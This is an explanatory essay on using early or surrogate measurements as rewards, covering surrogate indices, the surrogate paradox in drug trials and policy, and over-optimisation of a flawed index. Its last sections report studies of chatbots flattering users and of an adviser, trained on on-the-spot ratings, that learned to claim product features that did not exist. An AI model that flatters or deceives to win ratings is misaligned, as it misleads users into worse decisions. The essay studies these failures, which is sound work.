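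Online companies have run many more tests, over much shorter periods. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 experiments on Netflix's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test arms, to check whether 14 days of data would have led to the same conclusions as 63 days. Their index, which used only early values of the measure they wanted to predict, led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time. Such agreement is fairly easy to reach because most changes had no significant effect. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% had a significant benefit at 63 days, and none were significantly harmful. Netflix would have launched 65% of all the changes that had a significant benefit at 63 days. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests than two-month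 tests to find as many improvements, but could run up to four times as many in the same period.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a day-long workshop. In their experience, effects seldom change sign between the short and the long run, although they named exceptions such as changes to pricing and content quality. They also found it hard to improve on the short-run version of an outcome as a predictor, such as using the first week's visits to predict visits six months later. They mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the same decision as the late outcome, which is easier than predicting the size of the effect. They preferred simple indices partly because managers stop trusting an index if nobody can tell them why it moved.

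These findings may not carry over to careers advice. Platforms mostly test small changes to a service that people already use, and what they call the long run is usually months. The short-run version of nine-year employment is early employment, a measure that is biased against the course. The experts said that short-run versions work less well for radical changes and for rare events such as travel bookings. Retraining for a new trade is more like those cases than like a new ranking of films.

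### Hidden traits that affect early and late results

In the job seekers' example, a certificate was associated with a 20-point increase in people's chances. Perhaps only 5 of those points came from the certificate itself, and the other 15 reflected the motivation of the people who used to earn one. The course also gives certificates to less motivated people, so its true effect would be −20 × 0.3 + 80 × 0.05 = −2 points, not the +10 that the index predicts. Surrogacy fails here even if the course has no unmeasured benefits. The few certificate holders in the job arm earned theirs unprompted and are more motivated on average, so knowing which arm someone was in still helps to predict their outcome. An index with this flaw would overvalue certificates, as the counsellors did, and nine years of outcome data would seem to support the mistake.

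**Past experiments.** The office can avoid the problem if it has earlier randomised trials with known late outcomes. Suppose one trial gave away certificates, which raised the share of people holding one by 40 points without affecting early employment, and steady work nine years later rose by 2 points. A certificate is then worth 2/40, or 0.05. If another trial raised only early employment, by 10 points, and steady work later rose by 3, early employment is worth 0.3. Motivation can't distort these weights, because a lottery decided who was in which arm. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, generalise this to indices of any shape. They look for a function *h* that satisfies

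E[*Y* − *h*(*S*) | *A* = *a*] = 0

for every arm *a* of every past experiment, so that *h* gets each arm's average late outcome right. In their basic model, the hidden trait must add to the outcome separately and not change what the early measurements are worth.

The workshop's experts preferred this kind of surrogate, but few of their organisations had enough long experiments to learn one. A simple weighted index needs at least as many experiments as it has measurements. The experiments must also be large, because chance differences between arms can have the same effect as confounding. If one arm happens to contain more motivated people, its early and late results will both be better, and a simple comparison across experiments will make it look as if the early results caused the late ones. Bibaut and colleagues deal with this by randomly splitting each arm's participants into two halves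 and combining the errors from one half with those from the other, since chance differences in one half are unrelated to those in the other.

In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) use past experiments more directly. In 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, they found that treatment effects changed over time differently from the outcomes themselves, which should not happen if surrogacy and comparability hold. They therefore predict the late effect from the early effects, without using individual outcomes, and learn the relationship only from the past experiments whose early effects looked most similar to those of the new experiment. When predicting the effect on day 55 from data up to day 19, this method had smaller errors than indices built from each arm's average outcomes. They had no individual records, so they could not compare the method with the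 ordinary surrogate index.

**Clues about the hidden trait.** An office without past experiments can try the method in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, which needs two extra kinds of measurement. One, *W*, could be a test score from before the programme. It has to reflect the hidden trait but be otherwise unrelated to the advice and the early results. The other, *Z*, could be a later survey of how confident people are about finding work. The course may affect it, but it must not affect the late outcome once we know the trait and the early results. The past cases must include both, while the experiment needs only *W*. Researchers then look for a function *h* with

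E[*Y* | *Z*, *S*, *X*] = E[*h*(*W*, *S*, *X*) | *Z*, *S*, *X*]

in the past cases, and compare its average between the arms of the experiment.

The method's test case was Job Corps, with earnings and employment in the second and third years as the early measurements. The programme raised weekly earnings in the fourth year by $15.30. The ordinary index predicted only $7.05, even though the researchers had split a single trial at random into "experiment" and "past cases", which guaranteed comparability. The index probably fell short because able people earn more both early and late, which hides the fact that giving up early earnings to train can raise later earnings. The proximal index, using a high-school equivalency certificate as *W* and English as a mother tongue as *Z*, predicted $16.43. That is much closer, but its 95% interval, about $1 to $32, includes the ordinary index's figure too.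 It is also doubtful that speaking English as a first language has no effect of its own on later earnings.

The ordinary index therefore worked well for Riverside's programme, which pushed people into jobs, but missed more than half the effect of a programme that trained people. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but if the difference is typical, an adviser that used this index to choose between a job and a course would recommend the course too rarely.

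If the office has neither past experiments nor suitable clues, it can at least work out how wrong the index might be. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the range of late effects that remain possible when surrogacy fails but comparability holds.

### From an index to a reward

A developer can use the index as a reward by putting *μ*(*S*, *X*) wherever the training method calls for the outcome. The job seekers' adviser could then learn from results after 18 months instead of nine years. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, put the index in place of the outcome in the doubly robust estimate, and calculate a score for each option:

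score of option *a* = *m*(*x*, *a*) + (*μ*(*S*, *X*) − *m*(*x*, *a*)) / *π*(*a* | *x*)

Here *m*(*x*, *a*) is the average index expected for people of type *x* who receive option *a*, and *π*(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the office assigned them that option. The second term applies only to the option the person received. Suppose the expected index is 0.65 with the course and 0.55 with the job, and the office assigns the course with probability 0.8. Someone takes the course and has both work and a certificate after 18 months, for an index of 0.80. The course then scores 0.65 + 0.15/0.8, or about 0.84, and the job scores its expected 0.55. Training favours the advising rule with the highest average score.

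Choosing between options is easier than estimating effects, because the index only has to rank the options correctly for each kind of person. If it estimates the effect of the course at 10 points when the true effect is 4, the advice is still right. An index that understates every effect by 3 points would give the wrong advice to people whom the course helps by 2, but each of them would lose only 2 points.

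Yang and colleagues tested the method at *The Boston Globe* to decide which digital subscribers to offer a discount. In August 2018 the newspaper gave 806 of about 45,000 subscribers a reduced price for eight weeks, choosing them partly at random. The researchers predicted 18-month revenue from six months of payments and reading habits, and trained a rule on the predictions. Once the 18 months had passed, they trained another rule on the real revenue. The two rules agreed on 72% of subscribers. The rule trained on predictions earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than the rule trained on real revenue, with an interval from $24 less to $5 more, so any loss was modest. Rules trained directly on early revenue did no detectably better than offering no discounts, and neither did a rule trained on predictions from only the first month, when the discount was still running.

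### Refitting the index

An index is based on how early results led to late ones under the advice people used to receive. Training an adviser on the index changes that advice, and may also change how early results relate to late ones. One participant in the platform workshop gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, and starts sending users a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before. An employment adviser could similarly steer people towards whichever certificate is quickest to get, and the index would still add the 20 points estimated from past cases.

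There is no standard interval for refitting. Sigerson and colleagues report that an index works well only for the kind of change it was learned from, and can become outdated as that kind of change evolves. Hartog and colleagues note that adding older experiments can improve predictions by providing more close matches, or worsen them because the experiments were run under different conditions. At *The Boston Globe*, Yang and colleagues ran a second experiment in July 2019 with six offers, five of them new. They found signs that the relationship between subscribers' characteristics and their responses had shifted within the year, so they used only the new data to choose later offers. They also kept assigning offers partly at random, so that each round served as the experiment for the next.

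A newspaper that cares about 18-month revenue can check its index against real results every 18 months. An office that cares about nine-year outcomes can refit its index every year, as another group of job seekers reaches the ninth year. To detect problems sooner, it has to check the index against intermediate results, as Athey and colleagues recommend. For example, it can use the 18-month measurements to predict employment after three years, and compare the predictions with what happened to people it advised three years ago. If the three-year predictions are inaccurate, the office has little reason to trust the index at nine years.

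Passing that check does not prove that the index works at nine years, and the workshop's experts agreed that nobody can validate an index without some long experiments. To validate its index, the office would calculate *Y* − *μ*(*S*, *X*), the error in each person's prediction, and compare the average error between randomly assigned arms. If the index predicts an effect of 10 points and the true effect is 5, the office would need up to 1,570 people per arm, by the earlier sample-size formula, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large employment office could do this if it kept randomising some of its advice and followed those people for the full nine years. It would also need to include advice with poor early results. Platforms usually stop such experiments early, so they have little evidence on whether their indices correctly predict the effects of harmful changes.

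## When early measurements point the wrong way

A flawed surrogate usually makes an effect look too large or too small, but it can also make the effect appear to go in the wrong direction. A treatment can improve a surrogate that predicts good outcomes and still make the outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007).

Suppose that 10% of heart patients with irregular heartbeats die within a year, compared with 5% of those with regular heartbeats. A drug restores a regular heartbeat in 80% of the patients with irregular ones. A developer who looked only at heartbeats would predict that 6% of treated patients will die (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10%). But the drug also damages the heart in a way that adds 6 percentage points to each treated patient's risk. The true death rate is therefore 12%, which means two more deaths per hundred patients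 than without the drug.

The developer could not discover this by checking that the surrogate still predicts survival. Among treated patients, 11% of those with regular heartbeats die, compared with 16% of the others, so a regular heartbeat is as good a sign as before. To find the harm, the developer has to know who died in both the treated and untreated groups, and compare patients with the same heartbeat. Among those with regular heartbeats, 11% of treated patients die, compared with 5% of untreated patients.

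### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s many doctors gave drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with these beats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, the trial enrolled 1,498 people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, so they knew in advance that the surrogate measure, the number of extra beats, would improve.

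In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers gave 755 patients encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on the placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives one-year survival as 90% with the drugs and 95% without. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. Patients on the drugs had 3.6 times the risk of dying from an irregular heartbeat (95% interval 1.7 to 7.9), which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

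An adviser trained to suppress extra beats would have recommended these drugs, as many specialists did because they trusted the same surrogate. The review also warns that doctors later applied the result too widely, to heart conditions that the trial had not covered. Whether a surrogate works or fails in a trial, the result applies only to the kinds of patients and drugs tested.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes three dangers that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele suggested looking for in any surrogate. The first is that the treatment directly harms the outcome. The second is that a hidden third factor links the surrogate to the outcome, as motivation might link certificates to later work. The third is that the treatment improves the surrogate in one group of people, while the outcome depends on the surrogate in a different group.

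Bibaut and colleagues describe a case of this last kind in video streaming. For example, suppose a change makes 800 loyal subscribers watch two hours more a week and 200 wavering ones watch one hour less. Average viewing rises by 1.4 hours. But the loyal subscribers would have stayed anyway, and if watching less makes each wavering subscriber 10 percentage points more likely to cancel, the service loses 20 customers.

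### Tumours and survival

Cancer researchers often use what happens to the tumour as a surrogate for survival, which takes too long to observe. One surrogate is the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Another is progression-free survival, the time until the cancer gets worse or the patient dies. To find out how well a surrogate works, researchers collect trials that recorded both the surrogate and survival, then calculate *R*², the share of the variation in the treatments' effects on survival that their effects on the surrogate explain.

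The table's liver cancer figures come from *Surrogacy of one-year survival for overall survival in advanced hepatocellular carcinoma*, and its breast cancer figures come from *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* by Filis, Filis and colleagues (2026). The figures for cancers that have spread to only a few places come from *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer*, and those for prostate cancer come from *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival*.

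| Cancer | Surrogate | *R*² with the effect on survival |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced liver cancer | Response rate | 27% |
| Advanced liver cancer | Progression-free survival | 58% |
| Breast cancer | Time until the cancer progresses a second time | 51% |
| Cancers with few metastases | Progression-free survival | 64% |
| Metastatic prostate cancer | Progression-free survival, judged from scans | 65–78% |

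These surrogates are informative but leave a lot unexplained, and they may do worse in practice than the table suggests. When Filis and colleagues used early readings of the surrogate to predict later survival, as a developer would, the figure for breast cancer fell from 51% to 31%.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug early based on a surrogate and require a further trial to confirm the benefit. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) looked at 46 such approvals of cancer drugs after more than five years. Only 20 had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life, but the FDA had given 29 of the 46 regular approval. Of the 48 regular approvals in the full dataset, 28 relied on tumour measurements, which are also surrogates, to confirm the benefit.

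*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examines 90 early approvals from 2012 to 2020. Trials had found longer survival for 27 and no such benefit for 30, and the effect of the other 33 was unknown. Naci and colleagues still estimate that early access gave older Americans about 76,000 extra years of life, over two thirds of which came from three approvals. Acting on surrogate measures therefore did more good than harm in total, and the public insurer paid about $263,000 for each year gained.

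Most of the disappointing drugs seem to have had little effect on survival rather than shortened it. *Overall survival benefits of cancer drugs initially approved* (2024) followed 38 approvals that the FDA had granted before enough patients had died to judge survival. Twelve later showed a statistically significant benefit, and 24 had results that were not statistically significant, which does not rule out a small benefit or a small harm. Naci and colleagues estimated that the drug shortened patients' lives in four of the 90 approvals they studied.

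Venetoclax, a blood cancer drug, shows how hard it can be to tell whether early measurements point the wrong way. In a multiple myeloma trial, 82% of patients responded with the drug and 68% without it, and progression-free survival also improved. But by the interim analysis, 21.1% of the venetoclax group had died, compared with 11.3% of the placebo group, according to Multiple Myeloma Hub's *FDA places partial clinical hold on trials involving venetoclax in multiple myeloma*. The FDA (2019) warned doctors about the extra deaths. Cortese (2025) reports the final results in *Venetoclax Combo Achieves Mixed Results in Relapsed/Refractory Multiple Myeloma*. Patients on venetoclax went 23.4 months without progression, compared with 11.4 months on placebo, but 40% of the venetoclax group had died, compared with 37% of the placebo group. The drug had about doubled the time to progression without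 improving survival, though the early deaths had made it look worse than the final results did.

The FDA's draft guidance, *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025), mentions other drugs that acted against tumours but were toxic enough to reduce survival. The agency now recommends that every randomised cancer trial check survival for signs of harm, even when the main result is a tumour measurement.

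Surrogates have a mixed record in other diseases too. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives the example of Jardiance, which the FDA approved because it lowered blood sugar in people with diabetes. Two years later, results showed that it also reduced deaths from heart disease. Aducanumab, by contrast, cleared plaque from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease but did not help them, and its manufacturer withdrew it.

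### Test scores and adult lives

In public policy, early measurements have been wrong in both directions. In the 1960s, researchers in Ypsilanti, Michigan, randomly assigned 123 poor children to either the Perry Preschool programme or no preschool. The children in the programme soon scored much higher on IQ tests, but their lead had disappeared by about age eight. An index based on IQ at that age would have predicted almost no lasting benefit. At 40, however, 76% of the programme group were in work, compared with 62% of the others, and 36% had been arrested five or more times, compared with 55%. With so few children, these differences are only rough estimates.

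Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters found something similar among more than 4,000 children who entered lotteries for preschool places in Boston between 1997 and 2003. Preschool had no detectable effect on their state test scores, but it raised the share who went straight from high school to college by about 8 percentage points.

In Tennessee, early scores gave too favourable a picture of the state's preschool programme. Researchers followed nearly 3,000 children who had applied to the programme, which admitted some of them by lottery. The children who attended were ahead at the end of the preschool year. By sixth grade, when they were about 12, they scored lower on state tests than the children who had lost the lottery, and they had more disciplinary problems. Sixth-grade scores are also only a surrogate for adult outcomes, and the Boston results are a reason not to treat them as final.

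A later measurement is not always a better one. In the Perry study, the first IQ scores were a better guide to the children's adult lives than the scores at age eight, but in Tennessee the first scores showed no sign of the losses that followed. Recording behaviour as well as test scores might have helped, since preschool in Boston reduced suspensions and juvenile incarceration without changing test scores.

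### Activity on Facebook after a month and after two years

Early results rarely reverse on online platforms, but Sigerson and colleagues list several reversals that involve the quality of what users see. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the quality signals from the formula that ranks posts. The most important of these signals had demoted clickbait and pages that existed mainly to show adverts. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more content. After two years, they were less active than other users.

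In another test, Facebook sent people only the notifications that seemed relevant to them. They spent less time on the site at first, but more than the comparison group after a year. When YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but was higher than the comparison group's after three months.

The YouTube test measured the same quantity early and late, so a poor choice of what to count did not cause the reversal. Users probably take a while to lose or regain trust in a service. Microsoft deliberately made its search engine Bing less accurate for some users. Those users put more effort into refining their searches to finish the same task, which could look like greater interest, but over time they came back less often.

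### Training an adviser on a surrogate

Training an adviser on a surrogate is much like searching through thousands of drugs for the one that looks best on a heart monitor, because training makes the highest-scoring advice more likely. The doctors who prescribed encainide had not done such a search. Advice can score highly because it helps people or because the surrogate overrates it, and the harder the adviser searches for high scores, the more it finds advice that the surrogate overrates.

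Early measurements can mislead by chance alone. Suppose 100 pieces of advice all give people a 60% chance of steady work, and the index predicts each one with a random error of about 5 percentage points. On average, the highest prediction will be about 72.5%, but choosing that advice still gives people the same 60% chance as any of the others.

Harm becomes possible when some advice scores well and is bad for people. In the standard method, training looks for the highest average reward minus *β* times the distance from the starting model. Let *π*₀(*a*) be the probability that counsellors gave advice *a* in the past, and *S*(*a*) the average index after that advice. If the reward is the index, and developers measure distance in the usual way (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the best rule is

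*π*(*a*) ∝ *π*₀(*a*) × exp(*λS*(*a*)), where *λ* = 1/*β*

With *λ* = 0 the adviser copies the counsellors, and a larger *λ* lets it pursue the index further. Increasing *λ* slightly changes the probability of each piece of advice in proportion to *π*(*a*) × (*S*(*a*) − average *S*). Multiplying by the true average outcome *Y*(*a*) and adding up gives

rate of change of the average outcome = Cov(*S*, *Y*)

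where the covariance is across the advice that the adviser gives at that *λ*. More training helps as long as the higher-scoring advice, among what the adviser currently recommends, also leads to better outcomes. Past records show only whether this holds at *λ* = 0.

The earlier index for job seekers starts at 30% and adds 30 points for having work at 18 months and 20 for holding a certificate. It predicts steady work for 55% of people who take the job and 65% of those who take the course, and we assume that both predictions are right. Counsellors have sent 50% of people to the job, 49% to the course, and 1% to a weekend class that gives everyone a certificate and then to a job. In this last group, 80% are in work at 18 months, so the index predicts steady work for 30 + 24 + 20 = 74% of them. The true figure is 45%, because employers dismiss people who turn out not to know the trade.

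| *λ* (per percentage point) | Job | Course | Weekend class | Predicted steady work | True steady work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (past practice) | 50% | 49% | 1% | 60.1% | 59.8% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 70% | 4% | 62.7% | 61.7% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 79% | 10% | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 74% | 22% | 66.6% | 60.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 35% | 65% | 70.8% | 52.1% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 74.0% | 45.0% |

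In the records of past practice, the index has a correlation of about 0.85 with the true outcome, which would have supported using it. Training improves outcomes at first, because the adviser moves people from the job to the course. Outcomes peak at about 62% and then fall below their starting level, while the predicted figure keeps rising. A developer who watched only the index would see steady progress, as with the onion orders at the simulated wholesaler. A reward based on human ratings can fail in the same way.

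### Limits, extra measurements and fresh outcomes

A developer can keep *λ* small to stop the adviser from moving too far, but can't tell where the peak is without outcome data. In this example, it works better to limit how often the adviser recommends each option. If that limit is five times as often as counsellors did, the adviser can send at most 5% of people to the weekend class. The highest-scoring rule then sends everyone else to the course, and 64% end up in steady work. The limit makes the adviser safer, but it also holds back any good option that counsellors wrongly neglected, so it preserves some of the errors that training on outcomes was meant to remove.

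Another defence is to use several surrogates. "You want to see multiple endpoints pointed in the right direction," Cliff says in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). The office could count a certificate only if its holder also passes a practical test. If everyone with an ordinary certificate passes but only 10% of people from the weekend class do, the index for the class falls from 74% to 56%, well below the course's.

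Extra measurements help less if they all miss the same thing. In the venetoclax trial, the response rate, the share of patients with a very good response, and progression-free survival all favoured the drug, but none of them measured its side effects. Infections caused eight of the 13 deaths during treatment in the venetoclax group, so a count of serious infections might have been more useful than another measure of the tumour.

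Fresh outcome data are the most reliable defence, because they show how well the surrogate works for the advice the adviser gives now. By the earlier sample-size formula, the office would need only about 100 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point gap between the course and the weekend class. Dismissals would probably start to appear in employment records long before the ninth year.

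### Checking a surrogate before using it

If earlier trials recorded both the surrogate and the outcome, a developer can start by checking how closely effects on the surrogate match effects on the outcome. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* describes a German health institute's standard, which uses the correlation between these effects across trials (the square root of *R*²). The institute considers a surrogate highly reliable if the whole 95% interval for this correlation is at or above 0.85, and invalid if the whole interval is at or below 0.70. For cancers with few metastases, the interval for progression-free survival runs from 0.64 to 0.91, so this surrogate meets neither criterion. The review adds that researchers should validate a surrogate separately for each class of drug. For an employment office, that would mean validating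 it separately for each kind of programme.

The size of the improvement matters too. In the same trials of cancers with few metastases, treatments had to reduce the rate of progression or death by at least 21% before researchers could expect any survival benefit. A developer who rewards every small gain in a surrogate ignores the possibility of such a threshold.

With data from a single earlier trial, the developer can check three conditions that together rule out the paradox, which *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out. If *S* is the surrogate, *Y* is the outcome, higher values of both are better, and 1 and 0 mark the treated and untreated groups, then for all values *s* and *y*:

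- P(*Y* > *y* | *S* = *s*) rises with *s* in each group
- P(*S*¹ > *s*) ≥ P(*S*⁰ > *s*)
- P(*Y*¹ > *y* | *S*¹ = *s*) ≥ P(*Y*⁰ > *y* | *S*⁰ = *s*)

The invented heart drug meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because treated patients die more often than untreated ones with the same heartbeat. Hsiao and colleagues point out that a surrogate can fail these conditions without causing a paradox, and that one that met them in an old trial may not meet them in a new one, where the link between surrogate and outcome may have changed.

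They therefore propose asking how much that link would have to change before the treatment became harmful. They simulate many altered versions of the link and count how often the estimated effect turns negative. For the training course, a simple calculation is enough. The course lowers early employment by 20 points and raises certificates by 80. If a certificate is worth *w* percentage points, the predicted effect is −6 + 0.8*w*. The effect is +10 at the estimated value of *w*, which is 20, and turns negative if *w* is below 7.5. The office can then ask employers whether the value of a certificate could have fallen that far. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) similarly tests whether a surrogate stays in line with the treatment's effect on the outcome across a range of possible populations.

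Once training has begun, developers should check which advice has become much more common and how many past cases support it. In the example, the weekend class goes from 1% of recommendations to 65% at *λ* = 0.5. If the office has 1,000 past cases, only ten people in them took the class, and the developers should find out what happened to those ten before trusting a prediction of 74%.

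## Using human judgement in place of the late result

An office without a trustworthy surrogate can ask people to judge the advice. A rating takes minutes and can reflect things that aren't in any file. But training on outcomes was meant to replace such ratings, because raters share mistaken beliefs.

### Where human error can enter

Even if the employment office waits nine years and trains its adviser on real outcomes, people have to make several decisions in the process. The table lists them, with the rating in the last row.

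| What people decide | How it can go wrong | Does the problem remain with real outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcome counts, for whom and over how long | The office rewards earnings and ignores health | Yes |
| Which variables to record | The files omit motivation, so a useful course looks harmful | Yes, unless the office randomises its advice |
| Which advice to try | No counsellor ever recommends the better option | Yes |
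| How to settle unclear cases | Clerks disagree about whether a string of short contracts is steady work | Yes, but the office can limit it |
| How good the advice is | Counsellors overrate certificates | No |

The choice of outcome depends on values, not data, but the office can reduce bias in how clerks judge unclear cases. Suppose these cases make up 10% of the records, and clerks who believe in training count 70% of them as steady work among people who took the course, but only 50% among people who took the job. The course then appears to help an extra two people in every hundred. If the office hides from the clerks what advice each person received, they will apply the same standard to both groups, even if that standard is odd.

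When people rate advice, they are predicting its results, and the office doesn't need that prediction if it waits for the real outcomes. Waiting is more useful when people's approval of advice can differ widely from the advice's actual effects.

### Grateful men and popular professors

The Cambridge–Somerville Youth Study gave some boys in two Massachusetts cities a counsellor to keep them out of crime. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) report in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* that psychologists sorted boys aged 5 to 13 into closely matched pairs, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get a counsellor. From 1939 to 1945 the counsellors visited about twice a month, tutored the boys, took them on trips and advised their families. Boys stayed in the programme for five and a half years on average. Wartime cuts left 506 boys in the study.

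Some thirty years later the criminologist Joan McCord traced nearly all of them. About two thirds of the counselled men who answered her questions said the programme had helped them. But the counselled men were more likely than those in the other group to have committed two or more crimes, to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, to have high blood pressure or heart trouble, and to have died before the age of 35. They also had less prestigious jobs.

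Even with hindsight, these men could not know how their lives would have turned out without a counsellor. A man who remembers a kind adult from his childhood may reasonably suppose that the adult did him good. McCord could check their judgements only because each man had a matched partner who had no counsellor.

It is uncertain whether the programme did harm. Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane point out that when McCord could not find one man in a pair, the other stayed in the analysis, which may have made the groups less comparable. Welsh and colleagues followed up the deaths 72 years after the programme and found no clear difference between the groups. The counselled men's risk of having died was 5% higher, with an interval from 1% lower to 11% higher. Two follow-ups before McCord's found no effect on crime. The evidence ranges from no effect to serious harm, and none of it supports the men's belief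 that they had benefited.

Universities rely on satisfaction too when they use students' ratings to decide which professors to promote. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) tested such ratings at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Everyone in introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and sits the same exams, which the professors mark jointly. All the students must later take courses that build on calculus.

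Professors whose students did well in the calculus course tended to get better ratings (a rank correlation of 0.36), while those whose students did well in later courses tended to get worse ones (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth for ratings and seventh for results in the calculus course, so an objective early measurement was as misleading as the students' opinions. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may have taught closely to the exams, which they saw in advance, while experienced ones gave students a broader understanding.

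These effects are small. Students whose professor was one standard deviation better than average at preparing them for later courses scored only about 0.05 standard deviations higher in those courses. The direct estimate of the link between a professor's early and late effects was negative, but chance could explain it. The ratings are harder to defend, because higher ratings went with worse later results on all six rating questions that Carrell and West report.

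### Flattering advice

A chatbot can earn good ratings by agreeing with people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed their actions 51% of the time.

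Cheng and colleagues had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering one became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In other experiments, which used imagined conflicts, neither the reply's tone (warm or machine-like) nor its supposed source (a person or an AI) clearly changed these judgements.

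A developer who trained on these participants' ratings would teach the model to flatter. The UK trial of personal advice from GPT-4o also found that people were more likely to follow advice when the model had flattered them. But Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the flattered participants' relationships suffered. The Reddit verdicts are also human judgements, and the strangers who made them had heard only one side of the story.

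### Ratings given before and after the result

Anyone who rates advice on the spot has to guess what it will lead to, and the adviser can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call such ratings foresight feedback, and ratings given after seeing the result hindsight feedback. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. If the adviser says so, the customer buys nothing, for a benefit of 0. If the adviser claims that the cheapest one has 8K, the customer expects a perfect purchase, worth 1, and gives a high rating, but ends up with an unsuitable television, worth −1. The lie therefore scores higher than the truth under foresight feedback (1 against 0) but lower under hindsight feedback (−1 against 0).

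In general, let *s* be the true state of the world, such as the televisions' real features, and let *z* be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. *U*(*s*, *z*) is the average benefit to a customer in state of mind *z* when the world is in state *s*. Then

foresight value = average of *U*(*s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from the customer's beliefs *b*(*s* | *z*)

hindsight value = average of *U*(*s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from a source *P*(*s*) that the conversation cannot affect

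In both formulas *z* affects what the customer does next, which is the purpose of advice. In the foresight value, *z* also determines the world the customer expects. The adviser can therefore raise its score by making the customer more optimistic, even though the televisions stay the same. This can happen without any developer intending it, because training reinforces whichever answers score best.

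Waiting for real results would take too long, so Liang and colleagues simulate them, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A language model acting as a world model predicts what the user will do and what will follow, and the rater sees this prediction before scoring the advice.

### Shoppers, diners and students

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about what to buy in an online shop, where to eat, and which online course to take. Only the adviser could see a table of three options with their prices and eight features, some of them unspecified. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger language model, played the user, simulated the results and supplied the ratings. A choice that failed the user's requirement scored −1, and choosing nothing scored 0. A suitable choice scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

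The table shows what happened in the shop when the adviser was Llama-2-7B. Ratings and benefits both run from −1 to 1.

| Ratings used in training | Average rating | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Given before the result | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Given after a result simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Given after a result simulated by the adviser's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With foresight feedback, the ratings rose throughout training while the benefit fell, until users would have been much better off buying nothing. The adviser had learned to claim features that the products lacked. The ratings and the benefit also moved in opposite directions for restaurants and courses. In the shop, the benefit fell less (to −0.51) when the training method learned from a fixed set of comparisons instead of continually generating new answers to score. This fits the earlier calculation,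 in which a flawed surrogate did more harm the harder the adviser optimised for it.

Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people to try two versions of the shopping adviser, both based on Llama-3-8B. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, questioned the adviser, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

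| Ratings used in training | Rating before the result (out of 5) | Rating after the result | Average benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given before the result | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Given after a simulated result | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

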